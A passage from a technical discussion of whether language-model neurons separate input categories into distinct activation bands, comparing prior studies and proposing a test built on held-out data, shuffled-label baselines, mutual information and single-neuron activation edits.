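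| Part of the range sampled | The 100 strongest tokens | The whole range for labelled texts | The whole range for labelled inputs |
| Source of the categories | Five clusters, made separately for each neuron | Dataset labels | Dataset labels |
| Main statistics | Cluster means, range overlap, similarity of embeddings | AUROC for pairs of categories | Separability score |
| Comparison with shuffled labels | None reported | None reported | None reported |
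| Result | Mixed, slightly purer at the top | Partly separate, most in BERT and least in Llama | Partly separate, more so in SAE features |

The two main studies match on only one row of the comparison table, as neither compared its results with shuffled labels. Both sets of measurements could come from the same model. Neurons in its first MLP might mix countries and flavourings among their strongest responses, while components near its output have different typical values for sports and business stories. The studies conflict in their general conclusions about neurons.

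Changing one row at a time would show which differences matter. For example, someone could repeat the AG-News measurements in GPT-2 with the MLP neurons of a late layer instead of the hidden-state components. If the topics separated equally well, the kind of neuron would not explain the disagreement.

### Setting up the test

A test that could decide between the hypotheses would go in this order:

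1. Choose one kind of neuron and one layer, and pick neurons from it at random.
2. Record activations from the whole range.
3. Fix the categories without looking at the activations, using two different category systems.
4. Split the inputs in half. Use the first half to set the edges of the bands and to assign a category to each band.
5. Use the second half to measure how well the bands identify the categories.
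6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with shuffled labels.
7. In neurons that pass, move the activation from one band to another and see what happens to the model's output.

Random selection matters in the first step because the most prominent neurons may be unusual. Haider and colleagues plotted six Llama components on AG-News, two each from the top, middle and bottom of their ranking. The topics overlapped least in the top two and most in the bottom two. Six components are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, a study of only top-ranked components would make separation look more common than it is.

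Strong activations are rare in ordinary text, so to sample the whole range, researchers can collect the same number of inputs from every level. This doesn't distort the share of each category within a level, but it does distort how a category's inputs divide between levels. Suppose dog breeds make up 50 of 100 high-level inputs and 10 of 100 low-level inputs. Five sixths of the dog breeds in this sample are at the high level. But if low activations are 99 times as common as high ones in ordinary text, only about 5 per cent of the dog breeds in that text are at the high level. The researchers would therefore have to weight each level by its frequency. They should also keep the inputs that belong to none of their categories and treat them as a separate category.

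The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish weak separation from none. Pichat and colleagues compared pairs of clusters adjacent in mean activation and found a significant difference in at most 2.2 per cent of neurons for any pair. With 20 tokens per cluster and their strict threshold, the test would easily detect clean bands, but it would detect a moderate gap of half a standard deviation less than one time in ten.

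The third step calls for two category systems because a neuron that mixes one kind of category may separate another. Topics and parts of speech would make a reasonable pair. Fereidouni and colleagues used both but averaged the scores over all neurons, so the averages can't show whether the same neurons separate both.

The band hypothesis is about the categories that a neuron responds to, and researchers can't know those in advance. They can draw up one long list of categories for all neurons, then use the first half of the data to find which ones affect each neuron.

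### Why the bands need fresh data

Anyone who can put the edges of a band anywhere will find bands in random data. A random ordering of 300 inputs from three equally common categories will contain about two runs of five or more inputs from the same category. Each run looks like a small pure band, but new inputs at the same activation levels would come from all three categories.

Pichat and colleagues provide an example of how much the edges matter. They divided each neuron's 100 tokens into four equal groups, and also clustered the tokens by activation, which allowed groups of different sizes. They then tested whether the average similarity within a group was above the neuron's third quartile.

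| Group | Layer 0, equal groups | Layer 0, clustered groups | Layer 1, equal groups | Layer 1, clustered groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations | 2% | 49% | 3% | 53% |
| Lowest activations | Under 0.1% | 26% | Under 0.1% | 34% |

The percentages are the share of neurons in which the group passed. The tokens and activations were the same in both versions, so the large increase comes entirely from dividing the range differently. Part of the increase is probably chance, because some clustered groups may contain only a few tokens, and an average over a few pairs varies a lot. Shuffling the tokens and repeating the whole procedure would show how many groups pass when activation and meaning are unrelated.

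Haider and colleagues did hold out some data in their experiments on pronouns, punctuation and verb forms. They used 400 examples of each category to rank components and set the ranges, and the other 100 to measure the effects of masking. The same split would work for testing the bands themselves. As with shuffling, all spellings of a word should stay together.

For each input in the second half, the guess is the category that the first half assigned to its band. The simplest measurement is the share of these guesses that are correct. If there are three equally common categories and activation level is unrelated to them, a third of the guesses will be right on average, however carefully someone chose the band edges.

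### A statistic that can detect a middle band

Suppose the second half contains 300 inputs, 100 from each of three categories, and the neuron's range has three bands of 100 inputs each.

| Band | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Low | 10 | 10 | 80 |

Category B is mostly in the middle, so its inputs rank above about half of the others and below the rest. If the order within each band is random, the AUROC for B against the other 200 inputs is exactly 0.5, the same as for complete mixing.

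The method AURA edits only neurons whose AUROC for the target category is above 0.5. It would therefore skip this neuron when the target is B, even though four fifths of B's inputs are in one band.

Comparing one pair of categories at a time, as Haider and colleagues did, avoids the problem in this example. The AUROC is 0.82 for A against B and 0.89 for A against C. But pairwise comparison can also fail, because B's AUROC against ordinary text can still be 0.5 if ordinary text activates the neuron at both high and low levels.

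Mutual information doesn't depend on the order of the bands. It measures, in bits, how much the band b reveals about the category c:

I = Σ P(b, c) log₂ [P(b, c) / (P(b) P(c))]

The sum runs over every combination of band and category. In the example, identifying one of three equally common categories takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Once the band is known, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the remaining uncertainty is:

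0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.1) = 0.92 bits

The band therefore provides 1.58 − 0.92 = 0.66 bits. The separability score discussed earlier is based on the same quantity.

The next table gives the mutual information for other divisions, always with a different leading category in each band.

| Shares in each band | Mutual information | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 1.58 bits | 100% |
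| 90 / 5 / 5 | 1.02 bits | 90% |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 0.66 bits | 80% |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 0.21 bits | 60% |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 0.014 bits | 40% |

### What mutual information is by chance

Shuffled labels don't give a mutual information of zero, because random groups never contain exactly equal numbers of each category. For N inputs, the average is approximately:

(number of bands − 1) × (number of categories − 1) / (2N ln 2)

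With three bands, three categories and 300 inputs, the chance average is 4/416, or about 0.010 bits. Shares of 40/30/30 give only slightly more, 0.014 bits. About one shuffle in five would produce at least that much, so a neuron with these shares would provide no real evidence against complete mixing. Shares of 80/10/10 give nearly 70 times the chance average.

With 3,000 inputs, the average expected by chance falls to 0.001 bits, and shares of 40/30/30 become clearly significant. But guessing the category from the neuron's level is still right only 40 per cent of the time.

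A search through a whole layer needs a higher threshold. If the 6,400 MLP neurons in a layer of GPT-2 XL were independent and unrelated to the categories, the best of them would reach about 0.06 bits on 300 inputs by chance. Researchers can allow for this by applying each shuffle of the labels to all the neurons at once and keeping the highest value. A neuron then has to exceed the highest value that a shuffle usually produces.

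The chance value also increases with the number of bands, which is one way small samples could inflate the SAE scores discussed earlier. Fereidouni and colleagues, who estimated activation distributions from histograms, note that more intervals make the estimates more accurate but take more computing. More intervals also require more data, or much of the result will be due to chance.

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) made early use of binned activations in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*. They studied a network with two recurrent parts that shared word vectors. One part predicted an image from its caption, and the other predicted the next word. For each hidden unit, they divided the activations into 20 bins, each holding 5 per cent of the values. They then calculated the mutual information between the bins and either the words or their grammatical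 roles, singly and in sequences of two or three.

Kádár and colleagues took the median over the units in each part and calculated the ratio of the two medians. The ratio was much higher for grammatical roles than for words, so they concluded that the next-word part was more sensitive to grammar. They resampled the data 5,000 times to measure how much the ratio varied, but resampling doesn't remove the contribution from chance.

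That contribution is larger for words, because there are far more distinct words than grammatical roles, and it pulls the ratio towards 1. If the true values for the two parts were 0.2 and 0.1 bits, the ratio would be 2, but an extra 0.5 bits of chance information in each would reduce it to 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2. Some of the difference between words and grammatical roles could therefore come from the number of categories. Their method can detect a middle band, but they used it to compare kinds of information and didn't check whether any unit had separate bands.

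### Finding where the information is

A single total for the information that activation gives about category can't distinguish a top band containing only one category from moderate separation throughout the range. Suppose the 30 highest of 300 inputs are all from category A, while the other 270 contain 70 from A, 100 from B and 100 from C in random order. Dividing the range just below the top 30 gives 0.18 bits. Three equal bands give almost the same total if a different category makes up about 57% of each band and the other two make up about 21% each.

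Mutual information is a sum, so each band's contribution can be calculated separately. In the pure-top example, the top tenth of the inputs contributes 0.16 of the 0.18 bits, or about 90 per cent. With shares of 57/21/21, each band contributes a third. A study should therefore report each band's contribution as well as the total.

The test should also report both P(c | a in B) and P(a in B | c), because a band can be pure and still miss most of its category. In the pure-top example, the top tenth is completely pure but contains only 30 of the 100 inputs from A.

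### Moving a neuron from one band to another

To test whether later layers use a neuron's bands, researchers could take an input from category A, change one neuron's activation to a value in B's band that a real B input produced, and leave the layer's other activations unchanged. If later layers distinguish the bands, the output should shift towards B. If they don't, the change should only strengthen or weaken whatever the neuron promotes.

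B should be a middle category, because the two accounts can make the same prediction for a category at the top. It is also not enough to check which category wins. Suppose A, B and C occupy the low, middle and high bands, and the output layer calculates these scores from the activation a:

A: 0  B: a − 1  C: 2a − 3

| Activation | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
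| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | A |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | B |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | C |

The answer changes from A to B to C as the activation rises, even though each category's score is a linear function of the activation and no unit detects the middle band. The network has placed the categories in order along a line, and B has the highest score in the middle because neither A nor C scores high there. The network would be using activation level to separate the categories, which could be useful for editing, but it wouldn't need a detector for each band.

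The differences between scores distinguish the two possibilities. With straight-line scores, a middle category can never gain on both neighbours at once. When the activation rises from 0.5 to 1.5, for example, B gains 1 point on A but loses 1 point to C. If the network detects B's band, B's score should rise relative to both A and C when the activation enters the band, and fall relative to both when it leaves at the other end. Comparing scores also helps because a single neuron will rarely change the final answer when the rest of the layer still indicates A.

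The experiment needs several controls for the size of the change:

- Move the same neuron the same distance in the opposite direction. Fixed weights predict an equal and opposite effect.
- Move it past B's band. Fixed weights predict that the effect will keep growing.
- Change a different neuron by an amount that alters the hidden state equally. This shows what any change of that size does.
- Keep the normalisation factor at its original value, then repeat the edit without this restriction. This shows how much of the effect comes from rescaling the other components.

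Changing one neuron at a time also addresses the objection that range masking does less harm only because it makes fewer changes. Changing many neurons together would be much less informative. If every neuron in the layer took its value from the same B input, later layers would receive exactly what they receive for that input, and the model would output B whether or not any neuron had bands.

A lack of effect would be harder to interpret than a clear shift towards B. The edited state combines B's level in one neuron with A's levels everywhere else, and this combination may never have occurred in training. Later layers might also respond only when several neurons are at B's levels. A sensible next step would be to edit small groups of neurons and, as a control, move the same groups equal distances in random directions.

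### How close existing experiments come

Haider and colleagues' editing method could already carry out this test, because it can apply any function to an activation inside a chosen range, including setting it to a fixed value. But none of their experiments deliberately moved an activation into another category's band.

Their range-limited steering comes closest. It subtracts twice the difference between the two means, so if a component averages 5 for sports stories and 3 for the rest, a sports story at 5 moves to 1. That is as far below the other topics' mean as 5 was above it, so the new value needn't be typical of any topic. The method also changes every component whose activation is in the target's range, so it can't show whether later layers use any single component's level.

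Haider and colleagues replaced activations in one DBPedia-14 category's range with the Wikipedia average. Llama lost about 90 points of accuracy or more on that category in 13 of 14 cases, and between 27 and 57 points on the other categories. The existing results show how often Llama stopped giving the correct answer, but not which answer it gave instead.

The wrong answers would give a first indication with little extra work. If components have usable bands and the replacement values mostly fall in the band for companies, the model should tend to answer "company" for texts about artists. If the edit only damages the hidden state, the errors should depend much less on which category's band the new values fall in. The same check would work for another of their edits, which halves each activation in the target's range. If artists had a band around 4 and companies one around 2, halving would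 move a component from one band to the other, which is what the proposed test would do deliberately. Since these edits change many components at once, they could only supplement the single-neuron experiment.

Csordás and colleagues changed content at a chosen magnitude in their recurrent networks, but they edited directions across the whole hidden state rather than single neurons.

### What each hypothesis predicts

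The predictions below are for one neuron with three equally common categories, except in the first row.

| Test | Band hypothesis | Pure-top pattern | Mixing hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons from a layer | Most have separate bands | Most have a pure top only | Most have neither |
| Activations across the whole range | Each category stays in its own interval | One category reaches the highest levels, and all share the rest | All categories spread over the same levels |
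| Two category systems | Bands in at least one | A pure top in at least one | Close to chance in both |
| Bands applied to new inputs | Nearly all guesses correct at every level | Nearly all correct at the top, far fewer below | About a third correct |
| Mutual information against shuffled labels | Above 1 bit, with a contribution from every band | Above chance, mostly from the top | Close to chance |
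| Moving the activation into a middle band | That band's category gains on both neighbours | The neuron's usual effect grows or shrinks | The neuron's usual effect grows or shrinks |

If the middle band fails on new inputs, that would refute the band hypothesis for that neuron and those categories. The band fails if too few of the inputs in it belong to its category, or if too few of the category's inputs fall in it. Researchers should choose the minimum for both shares before they begin, for example 90 per cent. A neuron can meet both minimums and still fail the intervention. Its levels would then identify the categories, but there would be no evidence that later layers use the levels to tell the categories apart.

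The pure-top pattern would be wrong for a neuron if its strongest activations in the new data came from several categories, or if its lower levels were as pure as the top, in which case the neuron would have separate bands. Mixing would be wrong only if the category shares differed substantially from their overall values at most levels, so a 40/30/30 division would not be enough, even if it were statistically significant.

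Some neurons will fit none of the three hypotheses. For example, a neuron with category shares of 60/20/20 in each band is well above chance, but it has neither pure bands nor a pure top. For such neurons, the mutual information and the shares at each level are more informative than a choice between hypotheses.

Researchers can also estimate how common bands are by testing randomly chosen neurons. If they tested 300 from one layer, with enough data to recognise bands, and found none, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the layer's neurons have bands for the categories tested.
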